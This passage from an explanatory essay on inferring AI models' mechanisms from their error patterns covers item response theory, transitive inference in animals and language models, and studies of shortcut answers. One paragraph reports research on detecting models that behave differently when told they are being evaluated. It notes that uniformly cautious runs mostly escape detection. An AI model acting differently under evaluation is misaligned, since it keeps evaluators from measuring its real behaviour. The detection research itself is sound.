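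A third pattern is how errors change with difficulty. Item response theory, a family of statistical methods from human testing, estimates each question's difficulty from how many test-takers fail it and which ones. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses a common version in which the chance of a right answer rises along an S-shaped curve as ability increases relative to difficulty. Person-fit statistics then measure how well one test-taker's answers match those chances.

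Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each of five easy questions correctly and a 30% chance for each of five hard ones. Its expected score is 6. It could score 6 by correctly answering all the easy questions and one particular hard one, or all the hard questions and one particular easy one. The second result is about 194,000 times less likely. In human tests, such a result can mean that the candidate cheated or was careless. For an AI model, it could also be a sign of contamination.

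Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used person-fit to look for models that behave differently when they are being tested. On a benchmark of requests for harmful help, where refusing counts as the right answer, they told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. With a threshold set to flag 10% of ordinary models, person-fit flagged at least 90% of runs when the instruction applied only to one category of request or only after a trigger phrase, but 35% when it applied to every request. Most uniformly cautious runs went unflagged because they looked like stricter ordinary models. Person-fit can reveal an unusual mixture of successes and failures, but a shortcut that works equally well on easy and hard questions might not produce one.

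The last pattern is whether the same errors recur. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues sent 500 questions again to 16 model services and compared the answers with earlier ones. They correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models, even though a service does not reproduce its own answers exactly. In *CogArena*, Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found much less stability when models took psychology experiments through a web browser. They ran each of four models ten times on each of ten experiments, with new materials each time, and checked for signatures that people reliably show. In 60 of 139 combinations of model and signature, the signature appeared in some sessions but not others, so a single session could have suggested either that the model showed the signature or that it didn't.

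### When the reading is sound

An examiner should name the suspected shortcut before looking at the errors. Error Statistics' *BREAKING THE LAW! (of likelihood)* (2014), a blog post on the philosophy of statistics, argues that anyone who searches long enough can find a rival explanation that fits the data much better. In the extreme case, an examiner could propose that the candidate was bound to tick exactly those 20 wrong options. This explanation is worthless, even though it gives the errors a probability of 1, about 3.5 billion times the probability that random slips would give them.

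Less absurd searches can also mislead. If a candidate's wrong answers are random, the chance that 14 or more of 20 errors fall on the longest wrong option is about 1 in 1,100. But an examiner who tries 100 unrelated cues, such as the shortest option or the one with a number in it, has about an 8% chance of finding at least one that matches 14 or more of the errors.

When the idea of a shortcut comes from a model's errors, the examiner can test it on other errors. Luo and colleagues withheld a tenth of the answers given by 100 models and found that their statistical map of models and questions helped predict them. This held in all ten repetitions, even after accounting for each task and correct answer. But the withheld answers came from the same models and questions as the rest, so this doesn't show that the patterns would hold on new questions. Fernandez and colleagues instead specified 39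 signatures in advance, each with a statistical test and an expected direction.

Fernandez and colleagues also ran a program that pressed random keys and scored it for signatures. It averaged 0.18 out of 1, since some patterns appear by luck, while the models averaged 0.49 in sessions with enough data. Many sessions ended early, and 83 of the 400 had too little data to test any signature. When only some signatures in a session were untestable, the researchers left those out of the average, because a missing measurement is not a failure.

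Repeating a question helps show whether an error is stable, but the repeats are not independent evidence. The same is true of near-copies of a question. If the 20 errors in the constructed exam came from 10 pairs of near-copies, and the candidate answered both questions in each pair for the same reason, they count as only 10 independent errors, 7 of them on the lure, and the ratio falls from 153 to about 12.

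Wrong answers are also weaker evidence when scores are very high or very low. In the version of item response theory Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used, the information a question gives about ability is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the chance of a right answer. This is 0.25 when P is 50% and 0.0475 when P is 95%, about a fifth as much. They removed questions that every model passed or every model failed, which reveal no differences among those models. A candidate that scores at the level of guessing makes many errors, but these only show how it guesses, and guessing also accounts for most of its right answers.

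High-scoring candidates make too few errors to provide strong evidence. If a candidate makes 10 mistakes, with 7 on the lure, the proportion on the lure is the same as before, but the ratio is again only about 12. An examiner who began with odds of 1 to 99 would now put the probability of the shortcut at 11%. Searching through many cues also becomes far more likely to produce a false match. With 10 random errors and 100 unrelated cues, there is about an 86% chance that at least one cue will match 7 or more of the errors.

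With only 5 errors, a single answer can change the conclusion. The ratio is about 10 if 4 of the errors are on the lure, but about 1.2 if 3 are. A candidate who gets 95% of questions right would need to answer 400 to produce 20 errors, and one who gets 99% right would need to answer 2,000.

Mistakes in the answer key matter more when a model's score is high. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a way to find them using 114 models' answers to seven benchmarks. Of the questions the method flagged, 81% had a wrong label or no single defensible answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged questions. If the key is wrong on 3 questions in a 100-question test, it may account for three of the five errors recorded for a model that scores 95%.

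Fei and colleagues partly avoid the shortage of errors by recording the probability a model gives to every option, not just its final choice. A model that picks the right answer with 70% probability may put 25% on the longest wrong option, and that preference is visible even when the model answers correctly. However, some commercial services report probabilities for only the 20 most likely next pieces of text, so an outside examiner may get an incomplete picture of the strongest models.

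## Does the same error pattern show the same mechanism?

Transitive inference is the step from "A is taller than B" and "B is taller than C" to "A is taller than C". Psychologists have studied it for over a century, and *Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training* reports that at least 20 animal species have shown some form of it. Researchers have since given similar problems to language models. Many of these subjects have trouble with the same questions, though pigeons, people and language models may well answer them in different ways.

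### Pairs from a hidden series

Jean Piaget believed that children could not solve such problems until they were about seven. Bryant and Trabasso, whose work Zentall recounts, suspected that younger children could manage the logic but forgot the facts, so they drilled the children on the facts first. They also removed a shortcut. With three items, a child can remember that A is always the tall one and C never is, and ignore B. So they used five items, taught the neighboring pairs AB, BC, CD and DE, and then asked about B and D, each of which had been the taller in one pair and the shorter in another. Children as young as four succeeded. Phillips (2022) notes in *Transitive inference in non-humans?* that later studies with stricter controls put the typical age at about five.

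Researchers call this the n-term task, where n is the number of items. In the animal version, food replaces height. The experimenter rewards the animal for choosing A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E until it chooses reliably, then offers B and D together for the first time. McGonigle and Chalmers tried this with squirrel monkeys in 1977, and the monkeys did about as well as four-year-old children.

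The errors often show two patterns. One is the symbolic distance effect, in which accuracy rises with the distance between two items in the series, so B against F is easier than B against D. The other is the serial position effect, in which pairs from the middle of the series are harder than pairs near its ends.

### A mental line or a record of rewards

Both signatures make sense if the subject arranges the items along a mental line and compares their positions. When the remembered positions are blurred, items that lie close together are easy to confuse. Suppose each position is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of two places. The chance of putting two items in the right order is then

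Φ(d ÷ 2√2)

where d is the distance between them and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 64% for neighbors, 76% for items two places apart and 98% for items six places apart. Items at the ends are easier because they have neighbors on one side only.

An animal can make the same choices by tracking how often each item has been rewarded. In the five-item task, A always brings food and E never does, which makes the end pairs, AB and DE, easy. B and D are each correct in one pair and wrong in another, but their reward rates can still differ. Suppose an animal meets each pair 100 times and makes 5 mistakes on each end pair and 20 on each of BC and CD. It has chosen B 85 times and received food 80 times, or 94%. It has chosen D 115 times and received food 95 times, or 83%. An animal that picks the item with the higher reward rate will prefer B to D without working out any order.

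The philosopher Colin Allen, in *Transitive inference in animals* (2006), describes another way for B to gain an advantage, called value transfer, in which an item takes on some of the value of the rewarded item beside it. B appears next to A, which is always rewarded. Zentall and Sherburne tested the idea by teaching pigeons only two pairs, AB and CD. Choosing A always brought food, choosing C brought it half the time, and choosing B or D never did. Nothing in this training puts B above D, yet the pigeons tended to choose B when shown the two together.

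McGonigle and Chalmers cited the distance and position effects as part of their case that monkeys reason. But a simple neural network that De Lillo and colleagues trained by correcting its errors also chose B over D and showed both effects. Rewards can account for the effects because choosing A is always rewarded and choosing E never is, and items far apart in the series tend to end up with values that differ more. Errors that both accounts predict equally well don't help us choose between them.

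The two accounts are also more alike than they look, because both give every item a number and have the subject choose the item with the higher one. In *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, Singh (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on neighboring pairs from a hidden series. The transformers could then order pairs that were not in their training data. In a network trained on 15 items, correcting errors on separate pairs was enough to arrange the internal representations roughly along a line, and their positions on it correlated at 0.96 with the true order. The line was stretched at its ends, which Singh attributes to the end items having only one neighbor to hold them in place.

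Allen nevertheless thinks the distinction is useful for transitive inference. On the cognitive account, the animal stores the whole series as one record and can look up any pair in it, while on the associative account it has only links of different strengths between items and actions. Asked whether animals use reasoning or conditioned associations, Allen answers "perhaps 'Both'". Part of the evidence comes from Dusek and Eichenbaum, who studied rats with damage to the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory. These rats could still learn the separate pairs but did worse than intact rats at choosing between B and D.

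Individual pigeons can reach the same answers in different ways. In *Hippocampal lesion and transitive inference*, Lazareva, Kandray and Acerbo (2015) found that damage to the hippocampus impaired the choice of B over D only in birds that had not been relying on reward values. Before the damage, both these birds and those that relied on reward values could pass the test.

Allen also warns against judging animals only by the laboratory task. Pigeons may need months to learn four pairs, while a baboon in a troop of 80 has 3,160 possible pairs to keep track of. In one experiment, hens watched a stranger fight a hen that already dominated them. If the stranger won, the hens that had watched never started a fight with it and gave way when it attacked. They had watched only one fight, which leaves little time for gradual learning from rewards.

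### Setting the rewards against the order

Experimenters can separate the accounts by changing the rewards while keeping the order the same. Giving an animal many extra trials of D against E should raise the value of D, perhaps above B. *Mutations in neuroligin-3 in male mice impact behavioral flexibility* cites an experiment in which animals still chose B after this extra training. According to the same article, simple counts of past rewards cannot explain performance across the whole range of experiments, but more complex reward models fit it well.

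*Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training* describes a study in which monkeys learned a seven-item ordered list, A to G, and had a long run of trials with only F against G. This made F a frequently rewarded item near the bottom of the list. Associative models predicted that this would disrupt the monkeys' learning of the list, but it did not. In *Reward associations do not explain transitive inference performance in monkeys*, Jensen, Alkan and colleagues (2019) set up rewards that conflicted with the order, and monkeys still learned to choose by the order. These results are hard to explain if each choice follows expected reward alone.

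Camarena, García-Leal and colleagues (2018), in *Transitive Inference Remains Despite Overtraining on Premise Pair C+D-*, gave pigeons extra trials of C against D, in which D went unrewarded. The birds still preferred B to D. This is weak evidence about the mechanism, because the extra trials should make D less attractive anyway. However, the usual serial position pattern on the training pairs became distorted. An experimenter who treated that pattern as the mark of transitive inference would have concluded that the inference had changed, even though the birds still preferred B.

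Results also differ between species and individuals. In *Transitive reasoning in the adult domestic hen in a six-term series task*, all four hens did better than chance, and they found B against E easier than B against D or C against E. Past rewards failed to explain the choices of three hens but might explain those of the fourth. *Honey bees rely on associative stimulus strength* concludes that past rewards do explain the choices of bees trained with odors.

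People may use both methods too. Frank, O'Reilly and Curran (2008), in *Midazolam, hippocampal function, and transitive inference*, describe an experiment with a drug that badly impaired people's recall but improved their choices on new pairs. They suggest that the drug pushed people toward learning from rewards. The evidence is modest, with only 11 people per drug, but the improvement would be surprising if everyone had been reasoning from remembered facts.

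### GPT-4o in the animal task

Sunayana Rane and colleagues brought this tradition to language models in *Position*, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. They propose five principles for testing models:

1. Design control conditions as an opponent of your own explanation would.
2. Check that the result survives changes in the test materials.
3. Study the kinds of failure as well as the number.
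4. Keep claims about behavior apart from claims about mechanism.
5. Give the subject a fair chance to show its ability, and note its general limitations.

The fourth principle borrows a way of describing behavior from animal research. Adult meerkats give injured prey to pups that are too young to hunt. Biologists can call this "functional teaching" without claiming that the adults know what the pups have yet to learn.

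Rane and colleagues then tested GPT-4o on transitive inference. In their first experiment, they gave the model six neighboring pairs from a series of seven items in each prompt and asked about one pair. The items were animals in order of size, animals in reverse order of size, or strings of eight random characters. The relation was either the word "bigger" or the sign ">". The researchers asked about every possible pair in each of the six resulting versions.

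Their second experiment followed the animal task. GPT-4o saw two unrelated words, chose one and learned whether it was right. It had 60 training trials, ten for each neighboring pair, and picked up the correct choices within three to five trials of each. Then it met new pairs. The manuscript submitted to the conference gives these results:

| Task | Does earlier knowledge fit the order? | Accuracy |
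|---|---|---|
| Short questions about A and C, or B and D | Yes, the alphabet | 100% |
| Animals in order of size | Yes | 97% |
| Random strings | It has no bearing | 92% |
| Animals in reverse order of size | No | 78% |
| Trial-by-trial task, new pairs | It has no bearing | 40%, about chance |

In the first experiment, GPT-4o did best on the pairs stated in the prompt, and its few errors on those pairs came mostly from the middle of the list. Relative to those stated pairs, accuracy rose with distance in all six versions. Rane and colleagues compare these patterns to the serial position and symbolic distance effects in animals. They also conclude that GPT-4o lacks a general ability for transitive inference, because its performance depended so much on the wording and the materials. If both judgments are right, a system can show the effects seen in animals without having the general ability.

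Knowledge of animals probably accounts for some of this. A model that knows elephants are bigger than mice can answer questions about correctly ordered animals without reading the prompt, and pairs that differ greatly in size will be the easiest. When the order is reversed, the same knowledge leads to the wrong answer. GPT-4o scored 78% on the reversed order, so it cannot have relied on real sizes alone, or its score would have been near zero. Knowledge of animals doesn't help with random strings, but GPT-4o's accuracy rose with distance on those as well.

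The ends of the list offer another shortcut. In a prompt with seven items, A appears only as the bigger one and G only as the smaller one. A model could use this to answer every question about A or G correctly and guess on the rest. Its accuracy would still rise with distance, because items far apart are more likely to include an end. Two of the five pairs at distance two contain A or G, compared with both pairs at distance five. The table compares this shortcut with the blurred mental line and with a model that reasons from link to link and gets each link right 95% of the time.

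| Distance | Blurred mental line | Knows the ends, guesses otherwise | Reasons link by link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76% | 70% | 90% |
| 3 | 86% | 75% | 86% |
| 4 | 92% | 83% | 81% |
| 5 | 96% | 100% | 77% |
| 6 | 98% | 100% | 74% |

The distance effect in GPT-4o's answers therefore counts against link-by-link reasoning, but it doesn't show that the model had put the items in order. Its total scores are a little more informative. A model that copied the six stated pairs, knew the ends and guessed on everything else would get 86% of all 21 pairs right, or 80% of the 15 unstated ones. GPT-4o scored 92% on random strings, higher than either figure. An experimenter could rule out the shortcut properly by asking only about pairs without A or G, where a model that knows just the ends should score 50% at every distance.

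The 40% in the trial-by-trial task is harder to interpret. Rane and colleagues found no difference between distances, but they attributed this to a floor effect, because no question can look harder than another when a subject is guessing on all of them. If they are right, the lack of a distance effect is not evidence about how GPT-4o answered in the first experiment.

The choice of test pairs also matters. According to the manuscript, the test left out the end items, but the reported distances go up to six, and in a seven-item series only A and G are six places apart. If the test used only middle items, we would expect a model that had memorized each pair separately to guess. If the test included A and G and GPT-4o guessed on that pair too, it failed at something simpler than transitive inference, because it could have answered correctly by choosing the word that had always been right.

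The trial-by-trial task gives no indication that the words form a series. Allen points out that an experimenter could reward A over B, B over C and C over D, and then reward D over A. A subject that has learned only the neighboring pairs therefore has no logical grounds for preferring B to D. Pigeons that prefer B show how they tend to generalize, and a model that guesses may not share that tendency. The task also removed the relation and spread the facts over a long conversation at the same time, so the drop from 92% to 40% can't be attributed to either change alone.

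These results all come from one model, which OpenAI has since replaced with much stronger ones, so they are better evidence about what the distance effect can prove than about what current models can do.

### The opposite pattern

Small networks make it easier to see where the distance effect comes from, because researchers control everything the networks learn. In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on series of seven images. When the order stayed the same throughout training, the networks had to store it in their parameters. These networks were trained only on neighboring pairs but also ordered the other pairs correctly, and they showed both the distance effect and an advantage for end items.

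Other networks received a new order in every prompt, along with all the neighboring pairs. When the training questions covered only those pairs, the networks learned to find the matching pair in the prompt and copy its answer. They did better than chance on new pairs only if the pair included an end item. GPT-4o may have done something similar in the trial-by-trial task.

Geerts and colleagues also trained networks of this kind on questions about distant pairs. These networks did learn to make transitive inferences, but they showed no distance effect. Whether successful networks showed the effect therefore depended on how they had learned, so a missing distance effect is not a sign that a model lacks the ability.

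Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, looked for the reverse effect, in which accuracy falls with distance. They expected it whenever a subject has to reason link by link from facts it has just received. In one experiment, 40 people learned an order of seven pictures from feedback. They did better on distant pairs when tested on those pictures without clues. In the same session, they did worse and took longer on distant pairs when given new pictures and a display of the neighboring pairs.

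Familiar content can have the same influence. Russin and colleagues gave 99 other people eight statements about which animals were heavier and asked them about a pair. Accuracy rose with distance when the statements matched the animals' real weights and fell with distance when they followed a shuffled order. People given the true statements could have drawn on what they already knew, as GPT-4o could with its correctly ordered animals.

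They also tested 22 language models with freely available parameters, including reasoning models. The prompt included no facts for familiar orders, such as countries by population, but for new orders it included ten statements about the heights of eleven people. In 15 of the 18 models in this comparison, accuracy rose with distance on the familiar orders and fell with distance on the new ones.

A model that copies stated pairs and guesses on the others will do better on neighbors than on distant pairs, so a fall in accuracy with distance is not enough to establish link-by-link reasoning. The length of the models' reasoning is stronger evidence. Russin and colleagues cut the written reasoning off at various lengths and measured how much of it a model needed to reach 90% of its best accuracy. On the new orders, 18 of 19 models needed more reasoning for distant pairs, which copying would not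 explain.

GPT-4o had shown the ordinary distance effect on new orders, which in its case were strings of random characters. The results may differ because *Position* includes questions about the end items, while Russin and colleagues asked only about items well inside the series. The models and prompts also differed, so the end items may not be the whole explanation. Russin and colleagues did not repeat the trial-by-trial task that GPT-4o failed. Their models had up to 70 billion parameters and were not the strongest available in late 2026.

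Russin and colleagues know of no nonhuman animal that has shown the reverse effect. This doesn't show that only people and language models reason link by link, because animals usually learn each pair through many rewarded trials, and people who learn that way show the ordinary effect too. Phillips proposes a fairer test, in which an animal sees all the neighboring pairs on a screen, with a red dot marking the higher item in each, and then chooses between two items that were not neighbors. Every series would use new pictures, so an animal that chose correctly the first time it saw a series could not be relying on past rewards for those pictures. With a long enough series, the experimenter could also check whether the animal's accuracy fell with distance.

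## Do language models give the wrong answers a shortcut predicts?

The distance effect fits several explanations of transitive inference, partly because it is only a pattern in accuracy. Explanations are easier to tell apart when each predicts a particular wrong answer, as when Pfungst got Clever Hans to tap 20 times instead of 13.

Researchers can test language models the same way. They find a cue that correlates with the right answers, like option length in the constructed exam, write items in which the cue points to a lure, and count how many of the model's wrong answers are lures.

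In many studies, researchers change a test, find that accuracy drops and conclude that the model had been using a shortcut, without counting how many of the wrong answers are the ones the shortcut predicts. A shortcut would cause such a drop, but so would making the questions harder.

### Finding a cue

In *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) looked for cues in 19 multiple-choice benchmarks on subjects such as law, moral judgment and spatial reasoning. For each benchmark, they trained simple statistical classifiers to predict the right answer from surface features of the question, mainly its words and pairs of neighboring words. Such a classifier can learn that "not" often goes with the answer "false", but it can't follow an argument.

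They scored the classifiers with Cohen's kappa, which corrects accuracy for guessing:

κ = (accuracy − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

Kappa is 0 for a classifier that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. If chance is 50%, an accuracy of 60% gives a kappa of 0.2, and 80% gives 0.6. Kappa exceeded 0.2 on 9 of the 19 benchmarks, and it exceeded 0.6 on a test about corporate lobbying and on one about spatial reasoning.

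Pacchiardi and colleagues then compared how 44 language models from 11 developers did on the questions the classifiers got right and on those the classifiers got wrong. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer did somewhat better on the questions the classifiers got right. The evidence was weaker or absent for the other seven developers. Pacchiardi and colleagues call these findings inconclusive, because the questions the classifiers got right may also have been easier for a model with the ability being tested.

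The classifiers also had an advantage that a language model may lack, because they learned the cues from the benchmark's own questions and answers. A language model could have learned those cues only if its training data contained the same questions or similar ones. The study is good evidence that many benchmarks allow shortcuts, but testing whether a language model uses them requires new questions on which the cues are misleading.

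### Word overlap and trick questions

In 2019, Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen built a test called HANS, in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. In the usual training data, a second sentence that reuses the words of the first generally follows from it, so a model can do well by checking for overlap. HANS includes pairs on which this shortcut fails. For example, "The doctor paid the actor" uses only words from "The doctor was paid by the actor" but doesn't follow from it.

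BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and three older networks did reasonably well on ordinary questions, but when overlap was misleading they mostly accepted sentences that didn't follow. Every error on these misleading questions matches the shortcut's prediction because there are only two possible answers, so only the number of errors is evidence that the models used the shortcut. A model that couldn't understand the sentences and guessed would be right half the time, and these models did far worse.

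Open-ended questions allow a finer test, because a model can be wrong in many ways. For *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) wrote 150 versions of puzzles that psychologists had designed to tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In one, a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The camera costs $0.20, but the tempting answer is $0.40, which comes from subtracting $1 from $1.40. Hagendorff and colleagues gave the puzzles to OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to GPT-4 and to about 450 people, and counted tempting answers separately from other mistakes.

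| | Correct | Lure | Other wrong answers | Share of wrong answers on the lure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% | 15% | 84% |
| The same model, told to use algebra | 28% | 29% | 43% | 40% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% | 37% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% | 89% |

When GPT-3 was wrong, it gave the tempting answer, or lure, about as consistently as people did. Telling it to use algebra cut its lure answers by 51 percentage points but raised its correct answers by only 23, so it often replaced the lure with a different wrong answer. A drop in lure answers therefore doesn't by itself show that a model can solve the problem.

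The smallest models gave the lure less than 5% of the time and mostly gave irrelevant or confused answers. The lure became common only in larger models. A model has to understand a puzzle fairly well before it can fall for the lure, so a lack of lure errors in a weak model is not a sign of competence.

When Hagendorff and colleagues told GPT-4 to give the shortest possible answer without explaining, it still got 88% of the puzzles right, but it now gave the lure on 10%, which accounts for most of its errors. GPT-4 was therefore still somewhat prone to the lure, and had avoided it earlier by writing out the steps.

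Practice on similar puzzles may explain part of the newer models' success. Some of the puzzles follow the pattern "if 7 people take 7 hours to tailor 7 jackets, how long do 4 people take to tailor 4 jackets?" GPT-3's accuracy on these rose from 2% to 92% after it had seen two solved examples. The right answer is always the number of hours in the question, so GPT-3 could have improved just by repeating that number.

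Practice is a less likely explanation for the results on another 50 questions, which were much more varied. Each contained a false assumption, such as placing Barcelona's Sagrada Familia church in Madrid and asking who designed it. GPT-3 accepted the assumption in 72% of cases, and GPT-4 rejected it in 88%. To exclude errors caused by missing knowledge, Hagendorff and colleagues counted an answer as accepting the assumption only if the model gave the correct fact, such as the church's real location, when asked separately.

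### The pull of likely text

The lures so far came from looking at test questions or from studies of people. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) derived theirs from language models' training. Because that training is mostly next-word prediction, they expected models to favor likely word sequences even in tasks where likelihood should be irrelevant.

Their main example is a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A shift of 13, known as rot-13, turns "come" into "pbzr" and "code" into "pbqr". Every coded message has exactly one correct reading. McCoy and colleagues describe the decoding problem with Bayes' rule:

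P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

P(output) is how likely a sentence is before the model has seen the coded message, and P(input | output) is how well the coded message fits that sentence. For a perfect decoder, P(input | output) is zero for every sentence but the correct one, so P(output) makes no difference. A model that has learned the cipher imperfectly gives some weight to several sentences and leans toward the one that is the most ordinary English.

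Suppose the message is "Well, if they don't code, so be it", and "come" is 100 times as likely as "code" in that sentence. If the model's reading of the letters favors "code" by 1,000 to 1, the combined odds are still 10 to 1 for "code". If it favors "code" by only 10 to 1, the combined odds are 10 to 1 for "come". A model that can't read the cipher at all can rely only on what people usually write.

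McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on several tasks with one correct answer. They used sentences from a news site as likely answers and made unlikely ones by replacing some words and shuffling the order. For the acronym task, in which a model joins the first letters of a list of words, they compared common words with rare ones.

| Task | GPT-4, likely answer | GPT-4, unlikely answer |
|---|---|---|
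| Decode a rot-13 message | 51% | 13% |
| Put a reversed list of words back in order | 97% | 53% |
| Translate from Pig Latin | 83% | 28% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Form an acronym | 76% | 67% |

These gaps fit the prediction, but they are only drops in accuracy. People also find scrambled sentences harder to copy, which doesn't mean they can't copy.

The stronger evidence comes from a smaller experiment in which the shortcut predicted a specific wrong answer for every item. McCoy and colleagues took ordinary sentences, changed one word in each to a similar but unlikely one, and encoded the result in rot-13. When asked to decode it, both models wrote the ordinary sentence more often than the correct one. GPT-4 decoded "a bridge of their owl" as "a bridge of their own", changed "otters" to "others", and replaced "beige" with "big" in "a very beige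 responsibility". Poor decoding alone would be unlikely to restore the original sentence so often.

It is less clear when the model made the change. McCoy and colleagues mention other research in which models corrected typing errors in sentences they had been told to repeat. GPT-4 might therefore have decoded "owl" correctly and then changed it to "own", as if correcting a typo. An experimenter could check by giving the model the altered sentence in plain English and asking for an exact copy. If the model writes "own" in that copy too, the error is not evidence of poor decoding.

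When GPT-4 decoded a cipher poorly, its answers looked much as the formula predicts. They were on average 3.4 single-letter edits from the correct sentence in rot-13, but 68.4 in rot-10, a rare cipher. The rot-10 answers were often famous sayings. For example, GPT-4 decoded a message about a university professor as the opening of "To be or not to be".

Some mistakes had a different source, which McCoy and colleagues could see only because they read the errors as well as counting them. In rot-2, GPT-4 wrote "This decryption was engineered by the programming language of the time" for a sentence about a decision and the political climate. "Decryption" is a much rarer word than "decision", so the general likelihood of the words can't explain the choice. They suggest that words from the instructions, which mentioned decoding and ciphers, had carried over into the answer.

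### Common tasks and round numbers

A cipher that shifts each letter by 2 places (rot-2) is no harder in principle to decode than one that shifts each letter by 13 (rot-13), but it is far rarer on the internet. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3, which Julius Caesar used, and at least 50% with a shift of 13. It decoded only 2% with a shift of 2 and under 3% with every other shift. Someone who had learned the general method from shifts of 1 and 3 could also have decoded a shift of 2.

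*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. Claude 3 did well on some rare cipher shifts, but still did unusually well on the common shift of 13. It probably had a more general method than GPT-4 and also benefited somewhat from practice on the common cipher.

Other pairs of tasks show similar gaps. GPT-4 sorted words into alphabetical order correctly 80% of the time and into reverse alphabetical order 32% of the time. Reverse order might just be harder, so McCoy and colleagues also had GPT-4 sort numbers. Web pages mention ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 scored 82% on one and 80% on the other.

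Two wrong answers that McCoy and colleagues got from GPT-4 look more like poor attempts at a rare task than good attempts at a common one. GPT-4 got 33% right when it had to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and none when it had to multiply by 7/5 and add 31. In one example of the rarer calculation, the input was 328 and the correct answer was 490.2. The temperature conversion would have given 622.4, but GPT-4 answered 457.6. Another task was to make an acronym from the second letters of seven words. The correct answer was PARTIES and the first letters would have given AMPSFMA, but GPT-4 wrote PLEEGET. Two examples are too few to rule out that the model sometimes does the common task instead.

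Counting is another case where the errors matter more than the score. McCoy and colleagues gave the models lists of 1 to 100 words and asked how many words each list contained. Accuracy often jumped at multiples of 10, which are common numbers in text. Ignoring signs, accuracy correlated more strongly with how common a number is than with how large it is for both GPT-4 (0.84 versus 0.70) and Claude 3 (0.85 versus 0.66). For Llama 3, size was the better predictor.

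If a model answers "30" for every list that looks about that long, it will be right when the list has exactly 30 words and wrong when it has 29 or 31. Its accuracy could therefore jump at 30 even if it is no better at counting to 30. In one example, GPT-4 answered 30 when it had to count 29 letters. To tell how much of the jump comes from rounding, an examiner would have to count how many of the wrong answers are round numbers.

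### What changed with a reasoning model

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, in September 2024. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave it some of the same tasks in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. It did much better than GPT-4 on rot-13, but its accuracy still depended on how likely the answer was, ranging from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

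For o1-preview, the difference between common and rare tasks had almost disappeared. On acronyms, it scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters. With so few errors to compare, McCoy and colleagues looked for other signs of difficulty. OpenAI hid the model's written reasoning but reported its length, and o1-preview wrote far more when it had to use second letters. The researchers also made some tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", the model again did better at sorting into alphabetical order than into reverse order.

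Longer reasoning is a sign of difficulty, but it doesn't show that a model is using a shortcut. A person who can do long division also takes longer over an unfamiliar problem. McCoy and colleagues report o1-preview's accuracy and the length of its reasoning, but not how often it wrote the likely sentence in place of the correct one. Its accuracy gaps resemble GPT-4's, but there are no data on the errors that made the evidence of a shortcut convincing for GPT-4. Much stronger models have since replaced o1-preview, and its scores are a poor guide to what they can do.

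### Familiar problems with a small change

Researchers can also take a well-known problem and change a detail that reverses the answer. The wrong answer that a shortcut predicts is then the right answer to the original problem. The psychologist Tomer Ullman did this in 2023 with stories that test whether someone can keep track of what other people believe. In the standard story, a bag full of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". A person who reads the label without looking inside will believe the bag contains chocolate, and GPT-3.5 gave this answer.

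Ullman then made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered that they believed the bag held chocolate. This is the wrong answer a shortcut predicts, which makes it more informative than a vague or muddled one. But the model could have answered "chocolate" because it had memorized the familiar story, applied a crude rule that people believe labels, or failed to work out that a transparent bag lets people see inside, and the error doesn't show which. Ullman's test was also small and covered one model, now several generations old.

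Researchers have argued longer about letter puzzles, such as one where "abc" becomes "abd", so "ijk" should become "ijl". In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell gave people and GPT models these puzzles with new alphabets, some with 2 to 20 letters moved and others made of symbols. They first checked whether the models could name the next letter in a new alphabet, and the models generally could. According to *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (2026), people did about as well with the new alphabets as with the ordinary one, while GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much worse with the new ones.

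Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models' ability was less general than people's. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) disagreed in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, presenting evidence that language models can also solve the new puzzles. Part of the difficulty may be counting. A model could correctly identify the next letter in an alphabet it has never seen and still miscount when it has to move several steps. Its mistakes would then reflect an auxiliary demand, which is something a test requires other than the ability it is meant to measure.

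Which wrong answer a model gives could help to settle this. Suppose the new alphabet swaps "l" and "m", so that "k" comes just before "m". The correct answer to the puzzle is now "ijm". A model that relies on the ordinary alphabet would answer "ijl", while one that loses count might give any nearby letter. Both errors would lower the score by the same amount.

### Nested sentences

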